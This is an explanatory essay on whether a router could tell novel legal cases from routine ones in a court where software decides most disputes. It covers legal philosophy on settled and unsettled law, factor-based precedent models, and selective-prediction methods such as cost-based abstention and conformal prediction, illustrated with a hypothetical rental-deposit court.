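# Detecting novel legal cases and sending them to human judges

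## Dividing cases between automated and human judges

In a two-track court, software decides some cases and human judges decide the rest. The main argument for building one is capacity, since judges are few and expensive, and many disputes closely resemble thousands of earlier ones. Such a court needs a router, a component that assigns each incoming case to a track. Sending a case from the software to a human judge is called escalation.

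In many countries, courts settle disputes and also make and revise law one case at a time. A case that will change the law can look like any other when it arrives, so it isn't obvious what the router should look for. The central question here is whether a router could recognise such a case.

### How a two-track court would work

In a hypothetical court that handles only disputes over rental deposits, a tenant files a claim, the landlord answers, and both upload the lease, photographs and bank records. The router reads this file and gives it a score before anyone decides the case. If the score is below a threshold, the machine writes the judgment; otherwise, the file goes to a judge.

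The court's budget largely determines the threshold. Suppose the court receives 100,000 claims a year and has enough judges for 5,000. The 5,000 files with the highest scores then go to judges, and the machine decides the other 95%, a share called the router's coverage. Suppose also that the law itself ought to change in ten of those 100,000 claims. If the router's score is unrelated to whether the law ought to change, judges will see such a claim about once every two years.

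The router can send a routine case to a judge or leave the machine to decide a case that needed one, and the second error is harder to notice. A judge who spends an hour on a routine case will notice the mistake. If the machine decides a case that needed a judge, the file closes as usual and nobody looks at it again unless the loser appeals.

A case can also reach a human judge on appeal. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a tiered court in which AI handles low-level claims and a dissatisfied party can appeal to a person. Press reports that year said Estonia planned such a court for claims of up to €7,000. Litigants in a tiered court determine which cases a human sees by choosing whether to appeal, whereas the router in a two-track court assigns each case before it is decided.

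### Applying a rule and changing it

Suppose a statute requires landlords to return a deposit within 30 days after the tenant "moves out", minus the cost of any damage the tenant caused. A landlord who pays late owes double. The statute does not define moving out, but some years ago an appeal court held that a tenant moves out on the day the landlord gets the keys back.

That holding is a precedent, which is a past decision that later courts follow when the same question comes up. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a precedent from a higher court binds the courts below it. In countries that build their law on a comprehensive code, past decisions usually carry less formal weight, though judges still consider them. So if a tenant returns the keys on 1 June and the money arrives on 10 July, the landlord has taken 39 days and owes double. The judge in this case is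 applying a rule, so another judge or a competent machine should get the same answer.

Judges can also change rules. The mildest way is to distinguish a precedent, which means finding a difference between the old case and the new one that makes the old holding inapplicable. For example, a judge might hold that the keys rule does not cover a landlord who refused to take the keys. The precedent still stands, but it covers fewer cases. The most drastic way is to overrule the precedent. The appeal court might decide that its keys rule was a mistake and that the 30 days run from the end of the lease. Lower courts would then be wrong to apply the keys rule, even though they were right to apply it before.

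A trial judge who thinks the keys rule is foolish must generally apply it anyway, because only the appeal court or a higher court can discard it. A router that sends a case to a human trial judge therefore does not by itself allow the law to change. The judge can distinguish the precedent, or apply it while explaining what is wrong with it, which gives the loser an argument to use on appeal.

### The worry about lock-in

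Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that courts which mix human and AI decision-making will tend to freeze the law they start with. Crootof calls this "technological–legal lock-in". In Crootof's account, common law normally changes as courts first handle new problems by analogy to old ones and only later revise the rules. Most of the steps are small, but a series of cases can reverse the law even if none of them is important enough for a textbook. The bench also changes as judges learn new things, retire and die.

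Software interrupts this at several points, starting with the translation of law into code. Crootof recounts an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked groups of programmers to automate the enforcement of New York speed limits. Programmers told to code the letter of the law wrote software that issued an average of 498 tickets, while those told to code its intent averaged 1.5 for the same driving. Results varied widely even within the letter-of-the-law group, with a standard deviation of 453. Whichever reading of the law is coded becomes the rule in practice.

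Once the program is running, it is hard to remove because officials get used to it and interest groups that benefit from it lobby to keep it. Statutes have such defenders too, but Crootof thinks code is arguably harder to change than a statute or a precedent, because the people it affects may not notice that anyone made a choice. A model that learns from past decisions also repeats them, as Amazon's experimental recruiting program did when it learned to mark down women. Regular retraining would help, but Crootof expects courts to fall behind unless someone requires and funds the updates.

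The point about retraining is out of date, because a current language model can read a new appeal judgment and apply it the next day without being retrained. But the law could still stop developing. If machines decide nearly every deposit claim under the keys rule, very few claims will reach a judge who might question the rule, so the machines will have few new judgments to apply. Crootof infers this risk from how institutions and software behave elsewhere, and has no example of an automated court in which the law stopped developing.

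Freezing a legal norm is not always bad. Societies make constitutions hard to amend because they want to protect some rules from easy change, and Crootof accepts that a society could lock in a legal norm for the same reason. The difficulty is who chooses. Often it will be the firm that builds the system. If a legislature chooses, it gains power over all later legislatures.

Sending novel cases to human judges seems to address these concerns directly. If law develops by meeting new problems, then people should decide the cases that raise them, and machines can apply settled answers to the rest. The law would continue to develop while the court kept most of the savings from automation. Crootof concludes only that hybrid courts must leave human judges real opportunities to weigh values and take in changing social norms. The article does not propose routing novel cases to human judges or specify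 how to pick the cases they hear.

Crootof's paper raises an objection to sending only unusual cases to human judges. Hybrid courts are supposed to save human discretion for outliers, but when social norms shift, the decisions that now seem unfair are the system's routine ones. Crootof's example is American sentencing for cocaine, which differed dramatically depending on whether the drug was in solid or powder form. A defendant who got the harsher sentence was in the same position as everyone else convicted under that rule, so a search for exceptional cases would have missed them all. Human judges may also miss the problem if years of working with the system have led them to trust it or weakened their own skills.

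### Four things a router might detect

The word "novel" covers several different properties that a router could look for. Four of them matter for the rest of this discussion, and each has an example in the deposit court.

A landlord deducts £200 for a stained carpet. The tenant says the stain was there already, and the photographs are blurry. Judges have split almost evenly on similar cases, so a model trained on their decisions gives the tenant a 52% chance of winning. The outcome is hard to predict, but the legal question is old and doesn't need a new rule.

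Existing law can settle a case with unusual facts. For example, a llama escapes from a film set, gets into a rented flat and wrecks the kitchen. No earlier file in the court's records mentions a llama, but tenants only pay for damage they caused. This tenant didn't cause any, so the landlord must return the full deposit.

*A gap in the law.* The flat's lock opens with a phone, so there are no keys to return. The landlord counts the 30 days from the evening he deleted the tenant's access, and the tenant counts from the morning she moved her furniture out. Thousands of people live in flats like this, so the facts are ordinary, but neither the statute nor the keys precedent settles which date starts the 30 days.

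An outdated precedent from the 1950s holds that a married couple's deposit belongs to the husband, so a landlord who repays him owes the wife nothing. A woman pays the deposit out of her own wages and later separates from her husband. The landlord sends him the money, and she sues. The facts are common and the precedent fits them exactly, so the machine predicts with near certainty that she will lose. The prediction is correct under existing law.

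These properties can overlap. Judges who have to guess about phone locks may guess differently, which makes the outcome unpredictable as well. But the gap in the law can also stay hidden. If the first ten judges all happen to side with landlords, a model will predict the eleventh outcome with high confidence, even though no appeal court has ever answered the question.

A low-confidence prediction would not pick out a case governed by an outdated rule, such as the wife's claim, and neither would a search for strange facts or missing law. Past decisions can show that an outcome is uncertain or that a set of facts is rare, and a lawyer can check whether any authority covers phone locks, but whether the law *ought* to change is a judgement about values on which people will disagree. A router that flagged the 1950s precedent as ripe for overruling would already be making that judgement, which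 escalation is meant to leave to judges. Yet these are the cases that matter most to the lock-in argument, and they include some of the most famous changes in the law, such as the US Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954).

### Where practice stands in late 2026

Letting machines decide routine cases while sending novel ones to human judges is mainly a proposal. Some courts, including top courts in Brazil and Colombia, use software to sort incoming cases, which is different from letting it decide the routine ones. Several judiciaries have ruled out machine decisions altogether.

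In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits the courts to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". As Scottish Legal News reported in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026), the statement prohibits AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges have been testing AI on lower-risk tasks such as transcription, redaction and building chronologies. The judiciary will keep the policy under review, but the current policy would not allow automated judges to decide cases, even those that raise no new legal questions.

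Quebec's courts took a similar position a month earlier. All levels of the province's judiciary, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, adopted common guidelines. Their preamble, in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, describes judging as a fundamentally human function. According to the lawyer Kyla Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (2026), judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written themselves, but not to analyse facts, weigh evidence, reach an outcome or draft reasons. The guidelines are recommendations, according to the courts' press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). Lee also recalls a newspaper report in March of a Quebec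 judgment that cited invented cases.

Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it relied on nonexistent legal authorities that AI had probably made up, according to *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* in The Tribune. The judge held that an arbitrator cannot delegate the power to decide to a third party, let alone to a language model. Canada's Federal Court told Canadian Lawyer, for a survey of the country's courts, that it would not use AI to make rulings without consulting the public first, which leaves the possibility slightly open.

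The closest thing to an automated track is in private arbitration, where the parties agree to have someone other than a court settle their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened an "AI arbitrator" to construction disputes that have two parties and need no live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association had trained it on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

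The association lists the steps in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025). The parties submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the AI has summarised them correctly. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which the parties do not see. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award. The association still described the human role as central in June 2026, in *Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator*. So even here a person decides every case, at least formally. The value of that review depends on whether arbitrators scrutinise the drafts, and Crootof's concern that people come to trust the machine too much applies to them as well.

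The association advertises that cases using its tool finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but those figures come from early testing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel noted that as of March 2026 the tool had not yet produced an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

The association describes only those two filters, the type of case and the consent of the parties. When asked whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases, it answers "Not yet", and it excludes them by limiting the tool to a narrow class of dispute. Nothing checks for novelty within that class, so a construction claim that depends on a question no tribunal has answered can go to the AI for a draft if it can be argued in writing and both sides have agreed to use the tool.

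## Easy cases, hard cases and the limits of settled rules

The phone-lock claim needs a judge because neither the statute nor the keys precedent settles it. To pick out such claims, a router needs a test for whether existing law settles a case. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about where settled law ends, and since the 1980s a few researchers have tried to write programs that find the boundary.

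### Words with a settled core

In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, the Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought general words in rules usually have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. The judge applies the law as it stands to cases in the core, but has discretion to decide those in the penumbra because the rule does not settle them.

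The distinction between a rule's core of clear cases and its penumbra of unclear ones is close to a design for a two-track court, in which machines would decide the clear cases and judges the unclear ones. It also gives a reason to divide the work there, because a judge who decides an unclear case is making law, and a society may want people to do that.

Hart attributed the penumbra to "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in the 1940s. Waismann asked what we would say about an animal that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Nobody has decided whether "cat" covers such a creature, because nobody expected to need an answer. Vague words like "reasonable" have doubtful cases from the start, but open texture also affects words that seem precise, because no definition can anticipate every circumstance.

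The keys rule, for example, left little room for doubt until landlords began fitting locks without keys. A list of doubtful words given to the court's router on opening day would have included "reasonable" but not "keys". Better drafting won't remove the problem either. According to a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Hart saw good reasons for legislatures to use general terms such as "due process" instead of trying to list everything they want to regulate.

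### Fuller's truck

The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller thought Hart was wrong about the core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Neighbours who think it an eyesore invoke the ban on vehicles. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude this one. The example challenges the idea that language alone can fix a core. Fuller would have had little objection to the idea of a penumbra, as *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) points out.

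Fuller's other example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who was sitting upright and snoring at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and plainly expects the answer no. A router that compared the facts with the dictionary meaning of "sleep" would classify both cases as easy. A machine that applied the same meaning would then convict the passenger and acquit the other man, and neither file would show that the case was doubtful.

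Fuller accepted that some cases are easy. A noisy car must stay out of the park whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or pedestrians, so nobody has to decide which. That suggests a better test than dictionary meaning: list the rule's plausible purposes, and escalate a case if they lead to different results. The memorial would go to a judge because a truck on a pedestal makes no noise and doesn't endanger pedestrians, but may still spoil the view. The test would miss this conflict if nobody had listed protecting the view as a purpose.

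### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, rejected Hart's claim that judges have discretion when the rules don't settle a case. *The Unity of Interpretation* (Solum, 2010) describes how Dworkin's position became more radical. In his 1975 article *Hard Cases*, a case is hard when no settled rule dictates the decision. The judge first finds the possible rules that fit existing statutes and precedents. If those rules lead to different results, the judge chooses among them using the principles that best justify that body of law. On this view, the phone-lock claim already has a right answer, even if it is hard to find.

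A router could still sort cases as Hart's account suggests, but with a weaker justification. If judges discover the law in hard cases, the court can't defend sending those cases to people by arguing that only people should make law. It would have to argue that judges find the right answer more reliably than machines, or that the parties are entitled to have a person weigh contested principles.

By *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin had replaced his separate methods for easy and hard cases with a single one, treating easy cases as "only special cases of hard ones". Under this method, the judge always looks for the moral theory that best justifies the law as a whole, and follows that theory even where it conflicts with the plain core of a legal text. Solum suggests calling this the "instability-of-the-core thesis". The thesis fits *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court held that a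 murderer could not inherit from his victim, although the explicit rules on inheritance contained no such exception.

This later theory is much harder for a router to apply. Under it, a case is easy only if the best justification of the whole law supports the obvious answer. A router would have to interpret the law to find that out, and so would have decided the case before assigning it. It would also have to make moral judgments. The 1950s precedent seems to make the wife's claim to her deposit an easy case against her, but a theory that takes account of how the rest of modern law treats married women might make it just as easy in her favour.

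### Gardner's program

In the 1980s Anne Gardner wrote a program that tried to separate easy from hard questions in contract law. In her Stanford dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, published as a book in 1987, she argued that a legal program must distinguish questions it is competent to answer from those that lawyers could seriously argue either way.

The program worked on law school exam questions about offer and acceptance, the rules that determine whether two parties have made a contract. Gardner translated the facts of each question by hand into logical formulas. In *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, a review of the book, Evens (1989) explains that a network represented the order in which legal events such as offers and acceptances could occur, and that if-then rules defined the main legal categories.

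*An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues* (Gordon, 1990) describes how Gardner's program identified hard questions. Gardner stored competing versions of some rules, and a question was hard if its answer depended on a term that those versions defined differently. When a rule used a term that no other rule defined, the program compared the facts with stored examples, each a typical instance of the term. The question was easy if the facts matched an example exactly and hard otherwise. The program also used the examples to check answers it had derived from rules. If an example contradicted the rule, the program treated the question as hard and recorded both answers.

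Greenspun's *Computer-Aided Law?* goes step by step through the book's main example, which concerns a carload of salt. On 1 July a buyer telegraphs that it has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately, and asks whether the seller will supply one at $2.40 per hundredweight. On 12 July the seller telegraphs that it accepts the offer, with cash on delivery. The next day the buyer mails a purchase order whose printed terms allow 30 days for payment. Later that day someone else offers the buyer salt at $2.30, so the buyer telegraphs the seller to ignore the order. The telegram arrives a day before the order.

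The first telegram already raises a hard question. To treat it as an offer, the program had to satisfy nine conditions, and its search ended in eight places. Some were trivial, such as an attempt to treat the remark about having customers as the offer itself. The program reduced the eight to two possibilities worth considering. Either an offer was pending, or there was no offer because the terms were too uncertain or the buyer did not appear ready to be bound. After the last message, nine possible legal positions remained. The program produced a tree of the questions that a judge or jury would have to answer, without choosing among the positions.

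Gardner judged that the program performed adequately on a narrow class of problems. But exam questions don't represent a court's caseload well, because examiners write them to contain hard issues and most deposit claims have none. A test that demands an exact match would send many routine cases to judges. Gordon also suspected that the program identified too many issues, because it might classify a question as hard without checking whether the answer affected the outcome. Suppose a tenant gives the keys to the landlord's brother, who passes them on two days later. Lawyers could argue about which day counts, but if the landlord paid a week late on either view, the outcome is the same.

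Gardner later worked with the Special Master whom the US Supreme Court had appointed to hear *United States v. Alaska*, a dispute over who owned potentially oil-rich seabed. Gardner wrote afterward, in *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning*, that existing models could account for a "disappointingly small" share of the reasoning. Programs of the time usually worked with a single statute, while the Master's report cited more than forty, which nobody could have listed in advance. One question was whether to measure a three-mile limit from the shore or from the end of a mile-long pier. The main treaty favored measuring from the end of the pier, but the federal government argued for an exception, using a statute on the Trans-Alaska pipeline and the Army's rules for structures in navigable waters. A router that had only the treaty would have classified the question as easy. A current language model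 can search all of the statutes, but it may not detect that they leave a question open.

### When every interpretation agrees

Gordon proposed a definition of a clear case that does not depend on finding the one correct set of rules. It starts from competing interpretations, each with reasonable backing in a statute or a decision. A case is clear if all the known interpretations lead to the same result. The idea is similar to Fuller's remark about the noisy car, but stated formally.

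A case can fail the test in two ways. It is underdetermined if no consistent set of interpretations, combined with the facts, implies a win for either side, as with the phone lock. It is overdetermined if one consistent set implies a win for the tenant and another implies a win for the landlord, which can happen when two appeal courts disagree.

Gordon also counts a case as clear if the parties disagree only about the facts. The stained carpet dispute is therefore a clear case, even if its outcome is hard to predict, because the law is settled both if the stain was old and if the tenant made it. A router that tested for legal clearness would leave the claim with the machine, while one that tested for uncertain predictions would send it to a human judge.

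Gordon had not yet programmed the test for clear cases and expected it to require an extremely large amount of computation. In an expressive enough logic, a program can search forever for an argument that doesn't exist.

### Precedents as sets of factors

A simpler representation avoids that problem by describing each case with a finite list of factors, which *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines as stereotyped fact patterns that tend to favour either the plaintiff or the defendant. The philosopher John Horty used factors to define when a precedent binds a later court. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that in his "result model", a precedent forces the outcome of a new case if every difference between the two cases makes the new one at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

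Suppose the deposit court uses four factors. Two favour the tenant, who is the plaintiff: the landlord had the keys for more than 30 days before paying (p1), and the landlord had already let the flat to someone else (p2). Two favour the landlord: the tenant left furniture behind (d1), and the tenant never supplied bank details (d2). The only precedent has the factors {p1, d1}, and the tenant won because of p1. This precedent forces a win for the tenant in any new case that contains p1 and has no landlord factor other than d1.

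| Factors in the new case | Difference from the precedent | Result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p1, p2, d1} | p2 also helps the tenant | Forced for the tenant | Machine |
| {p1} | d1 no longer helps the landlord | Forced for the tenant | Machine |
| {p1, d1, d2} | d2 also helps the landlord | Open | Judge |
| {p2, d1} | p1 no longer helps the tenant | Open | Judge |

Unlike the model, a court can't leave a case open. Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that judges have to deliver a judgment even when there is a gap in the law. They recommend starting automation with simple cases, and the table is one way to identify which cases are simple.

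Horty's "reason model" also includes why the winner won. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out a version in which a precedent consists of its factors, its outcome and its reason. The reason is the set of the winner's factors that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh all the loser's factors. Here the court ranked p1 above d1, so a judge who hears {p1, d1, d2} can find for the landlord because of d2, or because of d1 and d2 together, but not because of d1 alone.

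The result and reason models can disagree. If the earlier tenant had both p1 and p2 but the judge relied only on p1, a new case {p1, d1} is open under the result model because p2 is missing, while the reason model requires a decision for the tenant. A router that used the reason model would escalate fewer cases, but someone would have to extract the reason from each judgment. Gordon points out that judgments do not uniquely identify their reasons, and later courts may read those reasons more broadly or narrowly.

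Real courts also contradict themselves. If another judge decides {p1, p2, d1} for the landlord, the next case with those factors has precedents that require opposite outcomes. The conflict may disappear once the router is given information about which court was higher or which decision came later. If it doesn't, the case should go to a judge. *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions* (Zheng, Grossi and Verheij, 2021) classifies hardness by the arguments available on each side and shows that it changes as decisions accumulate. A router would therefore have to repeat the test after every relevant judgment.

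### Trying the models on real disputes

Kevin Ashley's program HYPO, an early relative of these models, compared trade-secret disputes along 13 dimensions, using 30 precedents that Ashley had coded by hand. According to Greenspun, when Ashley entered real cases, HYPO cited many of the same precedents and made many of the same arguments as the people involved. Routing cases requires a different measurement, namely how often courts reach the result that earlier cases seem to force.

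Precedents also settle few of the possible combinations of factors when the list of factors is long. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a model with 26 factors, which allow 2^26 combinations, or about 67 million. Suppose half of the factors favour each side, and a plaintiff won a case that had three plaintiff factors and two defendant factors. This precedent controls a new case only if the new case has the same three plaintiff factors and none of the other 11 defendant factors. The remaining 12 factors can be present or absent, so the precedent settles 2^12, or 4,096, of the 67 million combinations. Real cases cluster in a small share of the combinations, so the precedent could settle a much larger share of actual disputes. Even so, a lawyer can usually find some factor that distinguishes a new case, and escalating every such case would soon exceed the court's budget.

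The paper therefore applies precedents to separate issues, such as whether a company took measures to keep its information secret. Each issue in its model has at most five inputs, so at most 32 precedents would settle it, and fewer than 150 would settle the whole tree. This makes the test practical if lawyers have already divided the subject into the right issues.

In the Alaska litigation, the Special Master used this kind of reasoning to decide whether the waters of southern Harrison Bay were "landlocked". Five earlier decisions concerned bays with a similar two-armed shape, and the Master could place them on a numerical scale. Southern Harrison Bay fell within the landlocked range, and neither side objected to the conclusion. But the same method failed for the islands off the coast. Earlier decisions about similar islands had relied on unclear and inconsistent theories, so the Master found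 that they gave no basis for inferring how to treat these islands. A router that compared only facts and outcomes could have missed this difference between the bay decisions and the island decisions.

One can also apply the comparison to a past decision by removing it from the collection and checking whether the others force its result. If they don't, the decision settled something that the others had left open. This makes it a landmark only in a limited sense, since an obscure ruling about missing bank details would qualify. A decision that overrules a precedent contradicts the result that the older case forces, so it looks like a mistake until someone records that the law has changed, even if it is the most important judgment in the collection.

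### A gap and a bad precedent

These models are better at finding gaps in the law than at finding the other three properties a router might look for. They also ignore strange facts that have no legal significance, so they don't need a separate factor for the llama, for example.

But the router finds a gap only if the factors describe it. Someone, or some program, has to decide whether p1 applies to the phone-lock claim, in which there were no keys. If they treat deleting the tenant's access as the return of the keys, the keys precedent applies and the result seems forced. They have then decided the open legal question while filling in a form, and the router won't send the claim to a judge.

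The test fails when a precedent is outdated, even if the coding is perfect. If the wife's claim has the same factors as the 1950s case, she must lose, and the system decides the claim without sending it to a judge. The more closely a case matches the outdated precedent, the less likely the system is to refer it. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld segregation, would have kept *Brown v. Board of Education* from reaching a judge in this way.

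Some models allow for overruling. The model in *When Precedents Clash* (2024) can output a win for the plaintiff, a win for the defendant or no decision, and it has a parameter for whether a court can overrule its own earlier decisions. The parameter doesn't specify when a court should do so. If the router escalated every case in which the court had this power, human judges would have to hear every case in an appeal court that could overrule itself. In a trial court bound by the appeal court's rulings, the router would escalate no cases on this ground.

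Gordon discusses cases that are clear both before and after a new interpretation, but with opposite results. Richard Susskind, who studied legal expert systems, had called them "retrospectively hard". Gordon's definition classifies them as clear, and Gordon defends this by arguing that people need to plan around the law as it is currently understood, even though a court may reinterpret it. That is reasonable advice for a landlord, but it means the router would treat the wife's claim as clear until a court changed the rule.

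A router could try to find the new interpretation first. Gordon argued that a program cannot compute the issues that depend on an interpretation nobody has yet found, but a program that invents arguments could find some of them. It would then need to judge which arguments deserve a hearing, because a determined advocate can find an argument against almost any rule. Gordon left open how to separate plausible interpretations from ludicrous ones. When the 1950s rule was new, most judges might have considered the wife's argument ludicrous.

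## Abstaining when the predicted outcome is uncertain

A router can predict how a judge would decide each case and escalate the cases whose predictions are uncertain, without having to determine what the law leaves open. The model learns from past files and their outcomes, so nobody has to list factors or interpret precedents. Statisticians call this selective prediction. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the idea to C.K. Chow, who in 1957 worked out when a character-recognition program should decline to answer.

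*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes abstaining on ambiguous cases from abstaining on cases unlike any in the training data. The methods in this section address only ambiguity, which more data does not always reduce. For example, if blurry photographs hide the age of a carpet stain, the prediction will stay near 50% even after training on another ten thousand carpet cases.

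### From prediction to abstention

Selective prediction adds two parts to an ordinary classifier. The classifier f reads a file x and predicts an outcome, f(x). A confidence function g gives the same file a number, g(x), which ought to be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong. The court then picks a threshold t. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, write the combined system as h:

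h(x) = f(x) if g(x) > t

h(x) = abstain if g(x) ≤ t

In a two-track court, abstaining means escalating the case. Along with its coverage, the court needs to know the system's selective risk:

selective risk = cases the machine decides wrongly ÷ cases the machine decides

Suppose the deposit court tests a model on ten old claims. The model's confidence, from highest to lowest, is 99, 98, 97, 95, 91, 88, 80, 71, 60 and 52%, and it predicts the wrong outcome for the claims at 91%, 71% and 52%.

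| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 75% | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 50% | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, where smaller is better.

The curve depends only on how the confidence function ranks the cases. A model that gives 70% confidence to every claim and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless to a router because every claim gets the same score. If a model instead gives 60% to all its right answers and 55% to all its wrong ones, it is badly calibrated, but its scores separate the two groups perfectly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) concludes that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective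 prediction. Calibration does matter once the court wants the threshold to have a meaning, for instance by assigning a penalty to mistakes.

### The price of a wrong decision

Chow's rule derives the threshold from costs. Suppose a judge's review costs 1, a wrong decision by the machine costs 20, and a right one costs nothing. If the machine's preferred outcome has probability p of being right, deciding the case has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p), while escalating it costs 1. The machine should decide when

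20 × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.95.

In general, the machine should decide a case when p is above 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error). At 52%, letting the machine decide the stained carpet case has an expected cost of 9.6, which is more than the cost of review, so the case goes to a judge. At 99%, the expected cost for the wife's claim under the 1950s precedent is only 0.2, which is less than the cost of review, so the machine decides it.

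*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only has to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. The machine therefore treats claims at 96% and 99% the same way.

The threshold can differ by outcome. If wrongly refusing a tenant costs 40 and wrongly charging a landlord costs 20, the machine should rule against tenants only above 97.5% and against landlords only above 95%. Costs can also differ by case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of review varies from case to case. In principle, a court could assign a much higher cost to errors in cases that ought to change the law, since those errors also affect later litigants, but the router would first have to identify those cases. At a cost of 20,000, the threshold would be 99.995%.

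Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Suppose a model reports 96% on a group of claims but gets only 85% of them right. The rule leaves those claims with the machine at an expected cost of 3 each, three times the cost of sending one to a judge. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for each class of outcome.

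A court with a fixed number of judges may be unable to follow Chow's rule. If the deposit court's judges have time for 5,000 claims, and those are the claims below 80% confidence, the court is acting as if a wrong decision were only five times as bad as a review, whatever its official policy on errors. The rule also assigns every review the same penalty, regardless of how good the review is. *READY or Not* (2026) observes that the share of cases a system passes on does not show what happens to them afterwards.

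### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest confidence function uses numbers that a neural network already produces. The network computes a raw score for each outcome, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the tenant's score is 2 and the landlord's is 0, the tenant's probability is e² ÷ (e² + e⁰), or 88%. The larger probability is the confidence. This confidence tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025).

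Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 lowers the tenant's 88% to 73%. Scaling can make the model's confidence match its accuracy. But with two possible outcomes, it doesn't change the order of cases by confidence, so a court that escalates its 5,000 least certain claims would still escalate the same 5,000.

Monte Carlo dropout can change how cases rank by uncertainty. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from depending too heavily on a few units. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off during prediction, and runs the same case file through the network several times with different units off. If ten runs all put the tenant's chance of winning near 90%, the prediction is stable. If they range from 45% to 99%, it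 is unstable, even though one ordinary run might have shown 90%. The router can use the average of the runs or a measure of how much they disagree. Ten runs take about ten times as much computing as one.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, adds a statistical guarantee to an existing model. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a way to build on a predictor that already works well. The method gives a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single one. The usual version, which *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets out, calibrates these sets on cases the model was not trained on.

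Suppose the deposit court sets aside 99 decided claims for this. It gives each claim a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the outcome the judge reached. The court is willing to miss the right outcome in 10% of cases, a rate written as α. With n claims set aside, it sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, which here is the 90th.

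If the 90th score is 0.7, the court keeps every outcome for a new claim with a misfit of 0.7 or less, meaning every outcome the model gives a probability of at least 30%. When the model gives 85% to the tenant, the court keeps only that outcome, so the machine decides the claim. For the stained carpet claim, the model's split is 52% to 48%, so the court keeps both outcomes and sends the claim to a judge.

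The set will contain the judge's outcome at least 90% of the time even if the model is poor, though a poor model's sets will include both outcomes more often. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old claims and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new claim's misfit score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If the new claims come from a different mix of disputes, or from a time after the law changed, the argument about ranks no longer works.

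Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies to all cases taken together, but a court needs to know the error rate among the cases its machine decides. Suppose that, for 100 of 1,000 claims, the prediction set omits the right outcome. A set that contains both outcomes can't omit the right one, so all 100 errors occur in claims whose sets contain only one outcome. If 500 claims have sets with both outcomes and go to judges, the machine decides the other 500 and gets 100 of them (20%) wrong, even though the 90% guarantee still holds.

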